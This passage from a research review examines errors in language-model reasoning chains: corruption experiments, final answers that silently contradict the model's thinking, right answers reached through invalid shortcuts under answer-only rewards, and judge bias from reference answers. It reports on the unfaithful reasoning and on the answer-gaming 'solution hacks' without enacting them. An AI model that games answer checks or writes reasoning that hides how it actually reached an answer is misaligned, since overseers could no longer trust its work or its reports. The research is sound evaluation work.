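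The solutions came from GSM8K and ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Qwen 2.5-3B answered 97% of the problems correctly when it read the intact solution and 6% when it read only the question. Its accuracy was 98% with the first third of the solution corrupted, 97% with the middle third corrupted, and 21% with the last third corrupted. The last third includes the line that states the answer, so the drop to 21% doesn't by itself show that the important reasoning takes place at the end.

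When Garcia removed the answer line and left the reasoning as it was, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, a drop of 4 points compared with 76 with the answer line in place. The largest drop, about 6 points, now came from corrupting the middle third.

In another experiment, Garcia combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy depended mainly on the last line:

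| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The reasoning still raised accuracy from 2% to 40% when the last line was wrong. But a correct last line nearly always led to the right answer, whatever came before it.

The position of the line mattered as well as its content. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer in 59% of cases when it appeared at the end of a correct solution, but in only 2% when it appeared in a header before the question. Deference to someone else's text doesn't fully explain why models follow a wrong line, because Qwen 2.5-3B followed a wrong last line 69% of the time when it had written the solution itself and 63% when it hadn't.

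Larger models followed the wrong line less often. Qwen 2.5-32B did so in only 1% of cases. Garcia reports a rate of 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B, but that test used a more strongly worded ending, so the 59% is a fairer comparison with the larger model. The rate didn't fall evenly with size, since Qwen3-14B still followed the wrong line 48% of the time.

Removing the answer line can itself cause errors. Garcia first replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." With this replacement, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of the answer in 94 of 100 cases. More neutral wording prevented most of these sign errors, but the model's accuracy was still far lower than with the original line.

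Garcia also used 60 artificial problems whose solutions introduce the quantities at the start and don't state the answer at the end. On these, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 80% to 3% when the first third was corrupted, but only to 70% when the last third was. The damage depends on whether the corrupted part contains information the model can't get elsewhere, which may be the answer or the values needed to calculate it.

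These results support the simpler explanation of the large last-step drops that Zhang and colleagues found, because a wrong last step also puts a wrong answer just before the model gives its own. The support is only indirect, since the two procedures differ. The results also suggest that when the steps after an edit are left unchanged, a model may give the right answer only because the last line still states it.

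Cutting the chain off after the planted error removes this problem, unless the edit itself states an answer. Confidence injection does state an answer, and it had the highest propagation rate of Jia and Mu's textual edits. Premise contradiction, which only denies a fact, had the lowest. This ranking fits Garcia's finding, but the edits ranked differently on GSM8K.

Garcia also gives a reason to doubt that chains on easy problems contribute nothing to the answer. Qwen 2.5-3B got 1.5% of GSM8K problems right when it had to answer immediately, 2% when stopped after one step of its own solution, 14% after two steps, 27% after three, and 56% when it could finish. It evidently needed to write the steps. Gemma may be different, but a model can depend on its written work and still ignore one wrong line in it, because it can redo that calculation in the next line.

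### Wrong thinking, right answer

Reasoning models first write a long stretch of thinking, then a final answer that usually includes a short solution. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the thinking and the final answer can disagree after a planted error. They had GPT-5 write the start of the thinking, up to and including a wrong calculation. The model under test then continued the thinking and gave its answer.

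In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted error is 3 + 4 = 6. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continued from it, subtracted 6 from 16 and ended its thinking with $20. In the final answer it wrote 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18 without mentioning the change.

The conclusion of the thinking and the final answer disagreed in 55% to 77% of the GSM8K problems, depending on which of three DeepSeek models was used, and in 41% to 58% of a set of competition problems. The DeepSeek models corrected the error within the thinking in fewer than 6% of the GSM8K problems. Qwen3-4B corrected it there in 43% and showed the mismatch in only 20%. Whether the error counts as propagated therefore depends on whether the researcher checks the conclusion of the thinking or the final answer, and the two give opposite results for the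 Janet problem.

Phan and colleagues suggest that the models detect the error internally and correct it without saying so, which they call "hidden critique". They considered two other explanations. The model might remember the answer from its training data, or it might disregard its thinking and solve the problem again. To test these, they changed the set-up in several ways and counted how often wrong thinking still led to a right answer on GSM8K:

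| Set-up | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 8B | DeepSeek 14B | DeepSeek 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 55% | 77% | 74% |
| New problems with changed numbers and stories | 49% | 69% | 71% | 72% |
| Question hidden | 12% | 41% | 62% | 67% |
| Final answer has to begin "Based on my thinking above," | 12% | 32% | 55% | 63% |
| Thinking ends right after the planted error | 81% | 67% | 78% | 80% |

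The new problems make memory an unlikely explanation, since GPT-5 had rewritten them and their answers were different. The other rows are weaker evidence that the model isn't solving the problem again, because hiding the question doesn't remove the facts if the thinking repeats them. In the Janet problem, the thinking still includes the three eggs for breakfast, the four for baking, the 16 collected and the price, so the model can work everything out again. It does this in the published example, starting from 3 + 4 = 7. A model could do this without noticing that the earlier sum was wrong.

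Two other rows fit with this. The models recovered at least as often when the thinking stopped immediately after the error and they had to write the solution in the final answer. They recovered less often when they were instructed to base the answer on their thinking. On the competition problems, that instruction lowered the 32B model's recovery rate from 54% to 32%.

Phan and colleagues also compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally, as the models wrote final answers in correct runs with and without a planted error. They then added the average difference to the activations while the models did other work. This slightly improved the models' ability to find errors in solutions from ProcessBench, and subtracting the difference made them worse. Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted errors rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the difference added and fell to just above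 50% with it subtracted.

So the difference has something to do with checking. This is better evidence for hidden critique than the changes to the set-up provide, but it doesn't show that the model had located the planted error in any given run. A general tendency to check or redo calculations could have the same effects.

Recovery was also much rarer after natural errors than after planted ones, which matters for any attempt to train models to recover using planted errors. When the 8B DeepSeek model solved GSM8K problems without interference, its thinking reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of cases, and the final answer was right in only about a ninth of those. The comparison is uneven because a model's own errors tend to fall on problems it finds hard, while Phan and colleagues planted errors in every problem, including the many that the model could easily solve again.

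## Wrong steps that leave the final answer right

Planting an error that leaves the final answer right can test whether a reader checks the argument or only the answer. Such errors arise in several ways, and a researcher can produce most of them on purpose.

### How an error stays contained

Suppose a shop sells 12 pens at $3 each and 5 notebooks at $4 each, and the task is to find its takings. A correct chain calculates 12 × 3 = 36 and 5 × 4 = 20, and adds them to get $56. Each of these changes makes the chain wrong but leaves the final answer right:

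| Mechanism | Wrong step | Why the answer survives |
|---|---|---|
| The result is never used | "The shop sold 12 + 5 = 18 items" | The takings don't depend on the number of items |
| The question doesn't need the exact value | 12 × 3 = 38, when the question is whether the shop took more than $50 | 38 + 20 = 58, which is also more than 50 |
| Two errors cancel | 12 × 3 = 37 and 5 × 4 = 19 | 37 + 19 = 56 |
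| The writer repairs or abandons the step | "12 × 3 = 38. No, it is 36" | The later steps use 36 |
| The answer comes from elsewhere | 12 × 3 = 38 and 5 × 4 = 20, "so the total is $56" | The written numbers add up to 58, so the writer didn't get 56 by adding them correctly |

We can compare these mechanisms using F(v), the final answer we get if a step gives the value v and we recompute all the later steps. If the result is never used, F(v) is the same for every v, so no wrong value changes the answer. If the question doesn't need the exact value, whether the answer changes depends on the size of the error. With 12 × 3 = 28, the takings would be $48 and the answer would change. In the other three cases, F(v) is a wrong answer, and the solution avoids it only because the writer makes a second error, corrects the first one or stops following the written steps.

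When the answer seems to come from somewhere other than the written steps, the text may not show where. The writer may have silently recalculated 12 × 3, remembered the answer, or made an addition error that happened to cancel the earlier error.

A wrong method can also give the right value. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which leaves 1/4. The result is correct, so a reader who only recomputes it will not notice that the method is invalid.

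### Planting a contained error

The simplest method is to corrupt a step that the answer doesn't depend on. In a premise graph like the one Mukherjee and colleagues use, these are the steps with no path of arrows to the final answer. In the six-step solution of x² = 3x, step 4 states that a quadratic equation has at most two solutions, and no later step uses this.

The new wording should make the statement false without contradicting another line. Changing "at most two" to "at most three" leaves the statement true. Changing it to "at most one" makes it false, but the chain later lists two solutions, so a reader can spot the contradiction without knowing anything about quadratics. "Every quadratic equation has two different real solutions" is false, since x² + 1 = 0 has none, and doesn't contradict any other line.

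A test made only of errors in asides would mostly measure whether a reader checks asides. A researcher can also put an error in the main argument and choose a question whose answer it doesn't change. For example, if a solution writes x(x + 3) = 0 instead of x(x − 3) = 0, the sum of the solutions will be wrong, but the sum of their squares will still be 9. If a judge sees this slip with both questions and finds it only when the final answer is wrong, the wrong answer probably helped the judge find it.

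A researcher can keep the final answer right by planting two errors that cancel. For example, if a solution adds 12 × 3 = 36 to notebook sales of 20, the researcher can change the 36 to 37 and the 20 to 19, and the total is still 56. Both steps need labels, because a judge that reports only the second has found a real error but missed the first. The researcher can also plant a repaired error by adding a false line and then a line that corrects it.

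Whatever the method, recomputing the chain from the wrong step shows whether the error leaves the final answer right. If the later steps are left unchanged, the answer stays right even when the error would have changed it.

A language model can also write the whole flawed argument. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models to write a right answer with a flawed rationale, then asked each model to judge its own output. GPT-5's judgement matched the instruction about as often as chance. The study deliberately used no outside label for the rationales, so GPT-5 may have failed to write a flaw or failed to notice it. A researcher who makes test items this way needs an independent check of each rationale.

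### Contained errors in proofs

The closest thing a proof has to a final answer is its theorem, and no error in the proof can make a true theorem false. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the proof must change to fix an error than whether the final answer is still right.

Take the claim that the product of three consecutive positive whole numbers is divisible by 6:

1. At least one of n, n + 1 and n + 2 is even, and one is a multiple of 3.
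2. So n(n + 1)(n + 2) is divisible by 12.
3. So it is divisible by 6.

Step 2 is false, since 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. Changing 12 to 6 is enough to repair the proof. But if the theorem claimed divisibility by 12, the proof could not be repaired without changing the theorem.

Published theorems sometimes omit an assumption they need. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal into Lean and used AI models to look for mistakes. In seven of the papers, a theorem was false as stated because an assumption was missing. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, so a specialist would probably have taken them for granted.

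Recent AI-written mathematics contains many errors that people could repair. OSVerify, the proof checker introduced in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had overlooked. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the main conclusions still held after revision.

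Liu also describes an error in an early draft of his and two colleagues' proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude and GPT models found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found the error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected.

Other errors are more damaging. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, and within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. A repaired proof can also still be wrong. In another case that Liu describes, GPT-6 Pro repaired a major error in a proof it had drafted, and three further AI reviews found no problem, but OSVerify then found a different error that broke the proof. An error in a proof should therefore be considered contained only after someone has checked the repaired version.

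A repair may also prove less than the original theorem. GPT-5.6 Sol translated *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) into Lean at its author's request. The translation exposed gaps in the arguments for sizes three and four that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. But a later comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem in Lean relied on extra assumptions, which took further work to remove.

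Not every reported error is real. In August 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated proofs of ten results, including one about players who play n copies of a game at once. An early audit wrongly objected that a lemma in this proof had its condition backwards. The lemma requires that, given that the players have won every copy in some set D, their average probability of losing a remaining copy is above a threshold δ. Some remaining copy then has a losing probability above δ, so adding it to D multiplies the probability of winning every copy in D by less than 1 − δ.

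The auditors had read "winning" instead of "losing" in the condition. Players who always win satisfy the misread condition, but adding a copy to D then doesn't lower the probability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that the typeset formula has a bar over the event of winning, so it means the event of losing. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, and the auditors withdrew the objection in the revised audit.

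The software had in effect introduced a one-character error into a correct proof, and the auditors found it. The theorem also has a Lean proof, so if the Lean statement matches the written theorem, a real error in the written lemma would not have made the theorem doubtful.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Models often reach right answers by unsound reasoning without anyone asking them to. Mang and colleagues studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, which they had trained with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Four annotators examined its solutions to competition problems and sorted 131 flaws in solutions with right answers into six types:

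| Type | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected condition | 34 | 26.0% | Divides by x without checking that x ≠ 0, but the solution is x = 2 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | 16.8% | Crosses out the sixes in 16/64 |
| Generalization from a few cases | 21 | 16.0% | Tests n² + n for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is always even |
| Miracle step | 21 | 16.0% | Writes x = 1003 after some confused steps, without deriving it |
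| Unverified assumption | 18 | 13.7% | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the largest area |
| Error irrelevant to the answer | 15 | 11.5% | Finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, when the question asks for \|x\| |

Many of these solutions lack a justification but contain no false result. Labellers who count only false claims as errors would mark some of them correct, such as the solution that divides by x.

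Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps come partly from memory. To test this, they had the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other flaws.

They argue that guessing can't easily explain such high rates, because the answers to one of the competitions can be any whole number from 0 to 999, and 64 different numbers chosen at random would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. But the model could have estimated the size of the answer. For one problem whose answer was 809, its candidates included 807, 808, 809 and 810, which looks more like estimation than recall.

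Mang and colleagues then trained the model with a different reward, one that scored the whole solution against a checklist for the problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, but errors irrelevant to the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to more detailed solutions, which offer more chances for minor slips. A model's reasoning can therefore improve even as it makes more errors that don't affect the answer.

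Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for invalid shortcuts in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They define a "solution hack" as a solution that reaches the right answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning the problem is meant to test with a shortcut. Experts must also find the shortcut unacceptable, and it must not independently establish the answer. Testing candidate answers is legitimate if the solution covers every possibility, but it is a hack if the solution stops at the first candidate that fits without ruling out the others.

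Among answers that counted as correct, the share with such a shortcut ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. When solutions with wrong answers are included, shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to olympiad problems, and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

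These rates don't measure contained errors, because a shortcut may have no false steps. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size from the sixth root of the product, tested nearby numbers, and found six primes that multiply to the right value. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. But the product has only one factorization into primes, so the check proves that the answer is right, and many mathematicians would accept this solution.

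The rates also depend on a panel of three AI judges. On 300 solutions that experts had labelled, the panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but that doesn't follow for every model. If a share p of solutions are hacks, a panel with these error rates flags 0.61p + 0.17(1 − p) of them, which overstates the true share when p is below about 30%. The panel may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary solutions, because the 300 included an unusually large share of suspicious ones.

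Gemini's low rate may also be partly due to the voting rule. Normally, two of the three judges had to flag a solution. But Gemini was one of the judges and could not judge its own solutions, so both of the others had to flag them.

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found an even higher rate of unsound reasoning in two older models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning sound in only 49.6% of 117 solutions with right answers. None of the 13 right answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. The students marked down guesses and circular arguments as well as false calculations, so the rate of unsound reasoning here also includes flaws other than contained errors.

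### Physics solutions with a false step

Yeadon and colleagues counted only false claims as errors, and found fewer flawed solutions. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which gave 237 solutions in which any errors were the models' own. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but at least one false step. So about 16% of the solutions with right answers contained an error.

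They divided the 24 by the role of the error, and tested how often eight AI judges noticed that something was wrong. The judges did this once without the reference answer and once with it:

| Role of the error | Solutions | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, or in an exploratory branch | 8 | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| In a side claim that the answer doesn't need | 7 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
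| In a calculation, but the answer comes out the same | 7 | 57.1% | 55.4% |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 | 87.5% | 56.2% |

Two of the calculation errors cancel each other. One solution put the same wrong factor, either 1 or −1, into two parts of a formula. The final expression multiplies the two parts, so the factor is squared and equals 1. In one of the side claims, a model misdescribed a wave passing through a slab. The error affected the wave's phase, but the question asked only for its amplitude.

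In the last two solutions, the model's argument fails and its answer is right by luck. One question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is put on the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many values in a list are below 14. The model wrote that two of them were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

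In the other 22 cases, the error did not undermine the argument for the answer. A checker who wants to know whether the argument supports the answer could reasonably ignore most of these errors, but they count as misses when the task is to find any false step.

The labels are also uncertain, because the physicists and the AI debaters often named different steps. They still agreed more than three times as often as the 15.1% expected from random choices, and pairs of annotators in the pilot chose the same or adjacent steps 64.3% of the time. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 solutions with right answers. The labelers also knew the reference answer, so they may have overlooked other errors in solutions that reached it.

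### Judges who know the answer

Researchers often give an AI judge the reference answer, but Yeadon and colleagues found that this mainly helps the judge check the conclusion. They told the judges that the reference answer was correct, but warned them that a right answer can come from unsound reasoning. On solutions with wrong answers, the judges' recall (the share of flawed solutions they flag) rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, it fell by 8.3 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0.

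An overall score hides this difference. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of clean solutions accepted, rose from 0.637 to 0.796. Guessing would score 0.5. But a program that ignored the reasoning and flagged only the solutions with wrong final answers would score 0.888, even though it would miss all 24 solutions that had wrong steps but right answers, and could not identify which step was wrong in any solution.

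The judges did get better at naming the first error when they had the answer, finding the exact step in 37.9% of flawed solutions instead of 26.1%. They also named a step after the first error more often, in 34.7% of cases instead of 20.9%. This could mean they worked backwards from the wrong conclusion, but the experiment wasn't designed to show how they searched.

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from those with right answers in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the judges the same solutions and changed only the reference answer. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they told the judges that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The judges flagged these solutions 65.9 points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no reference answer.

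It is reasonable for judges to be somewhat less suspicious of solutions with right answers, since errors are much rarer in them. But the judges also accepted solutions in which they had already found an error. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact wrong step when given no reference answer. The judges accepted only 2 of these solutions when given the true answer, but 98 when given the false one. Even a stronger judge, Claude Fable 5, flagged 83.3% of the solutions when given no answer but only 19.2% when given the false one.

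The reverse swap made judges report nonexistent errors. Yeadon and colleagues took 50 solutions with no known error and told the judges that a wrong answer was correct. The share flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 165 of 199 newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step inside the argument instead of the conclusion. A judge can therefore blame a specific step even when its only evidence of an error is that the final answer differs from the one it was given.

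Judges can also receive a wrong reference answer by accident. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected the answers to the questions they kept, but a judge given the original key would sometimes have good reason to accept an incorrect solution.

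## Datasets that mark the faulty step, and how detection is scored

Among the main datasets that mark wrong steps, PRMBench contains planted errors, while PRM800K, BIG-Bench Mistake, ProcessBench, Hard2Verify and AdvancedMathBench contain natural ones.

### Planted errors: PRMBench

For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K, an older collection of labelled solutions to competition-style problems, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include wrong steps. The dataset has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 step labels. On average, a solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, and the first error comes at about step 8.

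The solutions fall into nine classes:

| Group | Class | What the altered solution contains |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Redundancy | Steps that the solution doesn't need |
| Simplicity | Circular logic | Steps that loop back to an earlier one |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | A false statement |
| Soundness | Step consistency | A step that contradicts another step |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | A rule that is valid elsewhere but not here |
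| Soundness | Confidence | A false statement made with great certainty |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisites | A missing condition or assumption |
| Sensitivity | Deception | A statement altered so slightly that it still looks right |
| Sensitivity | Multiple solutions | No error, only a different correct solution |

The last class has 165 solutions, written by the model QwQ, and each of the others has about 750. The two simplicity classes make up 24% of the dataset. Many of their "wrong" steps are true and follow from the steps before them, so most other datasets' labelling rules would count them as correct.

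Song and colleagues discarded outputs that didn't have the required structure. Five volunteers then checked 10% of the dataset and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct and reasonable. If the rest of the dataset is similar, up to about 500 of its 6,216 solutions contain a faulty change.

One published example shows that the location of a planted error can be debatable. The problem comes down to multiplying sin²(π/8) by sin²(3π/8). In the altered solution, step 8 introduces the formula for the sum of two sines, and steps 9 to 11 state and apply it correctly. The first false equation is in step 12, which replaces a value of about 1.31 with √2. The dataset marks every step from 8 to 15 as wrong, because the problem requires a product, not a sum. A judge that accepts steps 8 to 11 as a harmless detour and names step 12 gets no credit for finding the first error. The solution still reaches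 the right answer, and its last step, which the dataset marks as correct, reads "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x". A judge could classify the solution as faulty from that sentence alone.

### Early collections of natural errors

OpenAI's PRM800K comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). According to *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), it contains 800,000 step labels for 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. That is about 11 labels per solution. The labellers had the final answer to each problem but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method. They marked a step neutral if it was reasonable, correct and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress, and negative otherwise. A correct step could therefore be marked negative if its calculation was hard to verify.

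For about the first 5% of the data, labellers chose among candidate steps and could write their own if all the candidates were negative. This often produced long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress towards a solution. For the rest, labellers worked through complete solutions, stopping at the first negative step. OpenAI mostly gave them solutions with wrong answers that its process reward model at the time had rated highly, so they were labelling errors the model had missed.

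PRM800K is useful for training but is a poor test of localization. Its second-phase solutions end at the first error, so a judge could find the error by always naming the last step. Zheng and colleagues count only 90 complete solutions in the PRM800K test set.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 chains in which Google's PaLM 2 attempted five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic and completing sequences of brackets. The average length of a chain ranges from 5 steps for arithmetic to 24.5 for brackets. At least three people labelled each chain in the first four tasks. The labellers had no special expertise but almost always agreed on the first error, because the tasks leave little room for interpretation. A program labelled most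 of the bracket chains by comparing them with the expected steps.

In each of the first four tasks, 255 chains have a wrong answer and 45 have a right one, but the number with a labelled error varies. In logical deduction, 294 of the 300 chains contain a labelled error, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from flawed reasoning. In arithmetic, 238 chains contain one, so at least 17 chains with a wrong answer have no labelled error.

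### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues drew ProcessBench's problems from four existing collections, which range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The experts who labelled the solutions counted false calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts, and omissions that affect a solution's validity as errors.

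Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Many of those with right answers turned out to contain an error:

| Problems | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with an error | Share | Average steps in all flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 5.3 |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% | 6.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% | 8.9 |
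| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% | 8.6 |

Overall, 31% of the solutions with right answers (521 of 1,700) contain an error. On the Omni-MATH problems, a program that compares final answers with the answer key would miss 259 of the 759 flawed solutions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from these figures how often current models reach right answers by flawed reasoning. The share of right-answer solutions with errors rose with difficulty for all of the models, which suggests that checking final answers is least informative on the hardest problems.

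The labels are also less certain on those problems. The first three experts agreed on 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

### Newer datasets with harder proofs

Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify in October 2025 because stronger models had started to write proofs that older datasets didn't represent. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 problems from ten recent olympiads, and the dataset contains 200 of these solutions. Of the solutions, 78.5% are to open-ended problems, so a judge can't pass by remembering a final answer. Annotators, most with graduate training, labelled every step, and three rounds of reviewers checked the labels. The labels mark 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong. Under the strict standard used, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error or makes an unsupported claim, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet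 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

*AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, covers undergraduate and doctoral mathematics. Its problems come from university exams, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a Chinese student contest. One half of the benchmark tests whether models can write proofs, and the other contains 888 model-written proofs for judges to check. The researchers first had a model judge each candidate proof several times and removed those with obvious verdicts. Experts with doctoral-level training then read each remaining proof to the end and marked the first fatal error and any recoverable ones. Because of the filtering, these proofs are harder to judge than a random sample, so a score on this set probably understates how well a judge would do on ordinary proofs.

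### Why a judge that flags everything scores zero

ProcessBench combines two accuracies. Let *a* be the share of flawed chains in which the judge names exactly the right step, and *b* the share of correct chains in which it reports no error. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and it falls quickly when one of the two numbers is low.

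| Judge | *a* | *b* | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an error in every chain | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Reports no errors | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Suspicious | 95% | 45% | 70% | 61% |
| Balanced | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The first judge scores zero even though it identifies the faulty step in every flawed chain, because *b* = 0 makes the numerator zero. Its balanced accuracy, which is the ordinary average, would be 50%.

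Balanced accuracy and F1 can diverge widely. When Pandit and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for the first error in each Hard2Verify solution, it had a balanced accuracy of 49.4% and an F1 of 2.5%. Those figures imply that its accuracy was about 98% on one group of solutions, correct or flawed, and about 1% on the other. The 1% is presumably for flawed solutions, because Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges accept nearly everything.

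Plain accuracy, the share of all chains judged correctly, depends on how many chains are flawed. In BIG-Bench Mistake, a judge that never reported an error would get 11.33% on word sorting and 2.00% on logical deduction, because those are the shares of chains with no error. GPT-3.5 Turbo got exactly these scores when Tyen and colleagues gave it each chain as a whole, as we would expect if it rarely or never found an error.

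Outside ProcessBench, "F1" usually means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that the judge reports). This version also depends on the mix of correct and faulty chains. Tyen and colleagues used a weighted form of it to test whether judges could tell right answers from wrong ones by looking for mistakes. Since 85% of the answers were wrong, a judge that called every answer wrong would score 78%, but it would score zero on ProcessBench's F1. Pandit and colleagues call ProcessBench's version "balanced F1" to avoid confusion.

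PRMBench's own metric, the PRM-Score, averages two ordinary F1 scores over individual steps. One treats correct steps as the target, and the other treats wrong steps as the target. Song and colleagues write the formula with two weights, and their published results fit equal weights:

PRM-Score = ½ F1(correct steps) + ½ F1(wrong steps)

About 16% of the steps in PRMBench are wrong. A judge that accepted every step would get 91.5% on the first part of the PRM-Score and zero on the second, for an overall score of about 46. The process reward model RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepted 95% of correct steps and caught only 13% of wrong ones, but still scored 54.2. A judge can therefore get a middling PRM-Score while missing most errors.

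### Finding the step and labelling every step

*First-error accuracy* gives a judge credit only for naming the first wrong step, or for reporting no error in a correct chain, while *per-step accuracy* gives credit for every step labelled correctly. Suppose a ten-step chain has its first error at step 8, and the dataset marks steps 8, 9 and 10 as wrong. If a judge treats every step after its first objection as wrong too, its answers score as follows:

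| Judge's answer | Detects an error | Exact location | Within one step | Steps labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error at step 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| First error at step 7 | Yes | No | Yes | 9 of 10 |
| First error at step 3 | Yes | No | No | 5 of 10 |
| No error | No | No | No | 7 of 10 |

On per-step accuracy, the judge that accepts every step scores higher than the one that marks step 3 as wrong, even though only the second identifies the chain as flawed. The later the error occurs, the higher a judge can score by accepting every step.

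BIG-Bench Mistake, ProcessBench and Hard2Verify all require a judge to identify the exact step where the error occurs. If the judge only needs to direct a human reader to the right passage, an answer one step away might be acceptable. Allowing this can make a large difference. In the physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, annotators agreed much more often when an adjacent step counted as a match. But a match within one step is also easier to get by luck, and it is stronger evidence in a chain of thirty steps than in one of four.

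Hard2Verify reports separate scores for judging individual steps, judging the whole solution, and finding the first error in the same solutions. A judge can recognize that a solution is flawed without being able to find where it goes wrong. GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on steps and 89.7% on whole solutions but only 70.6% on first errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 85.7% on whole solutions and 52.5% on first errors.

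The wording of the question accounts for some of this difference. Pandit and colleagues also had the models label every step and took the first one labelled wrong as the answer. GPT-5's score on first errors rose from 70.6% to 76.7%, and Gemini's from 52.5% to 66.1%. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labelling every step makes a model inspect each one more closely. But eleven of the 23 models had lower F1 scores when they labelled every step.

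The two kinds of score can also conflict over how to label the steps after an error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tell their judges to mark every step after the first error as wrong, but PRMBench labels some of those steps as correct. The PRM-Score would penalize a judge for following that instruction, so the researchers use first-error accuracy on PRMBench instead.

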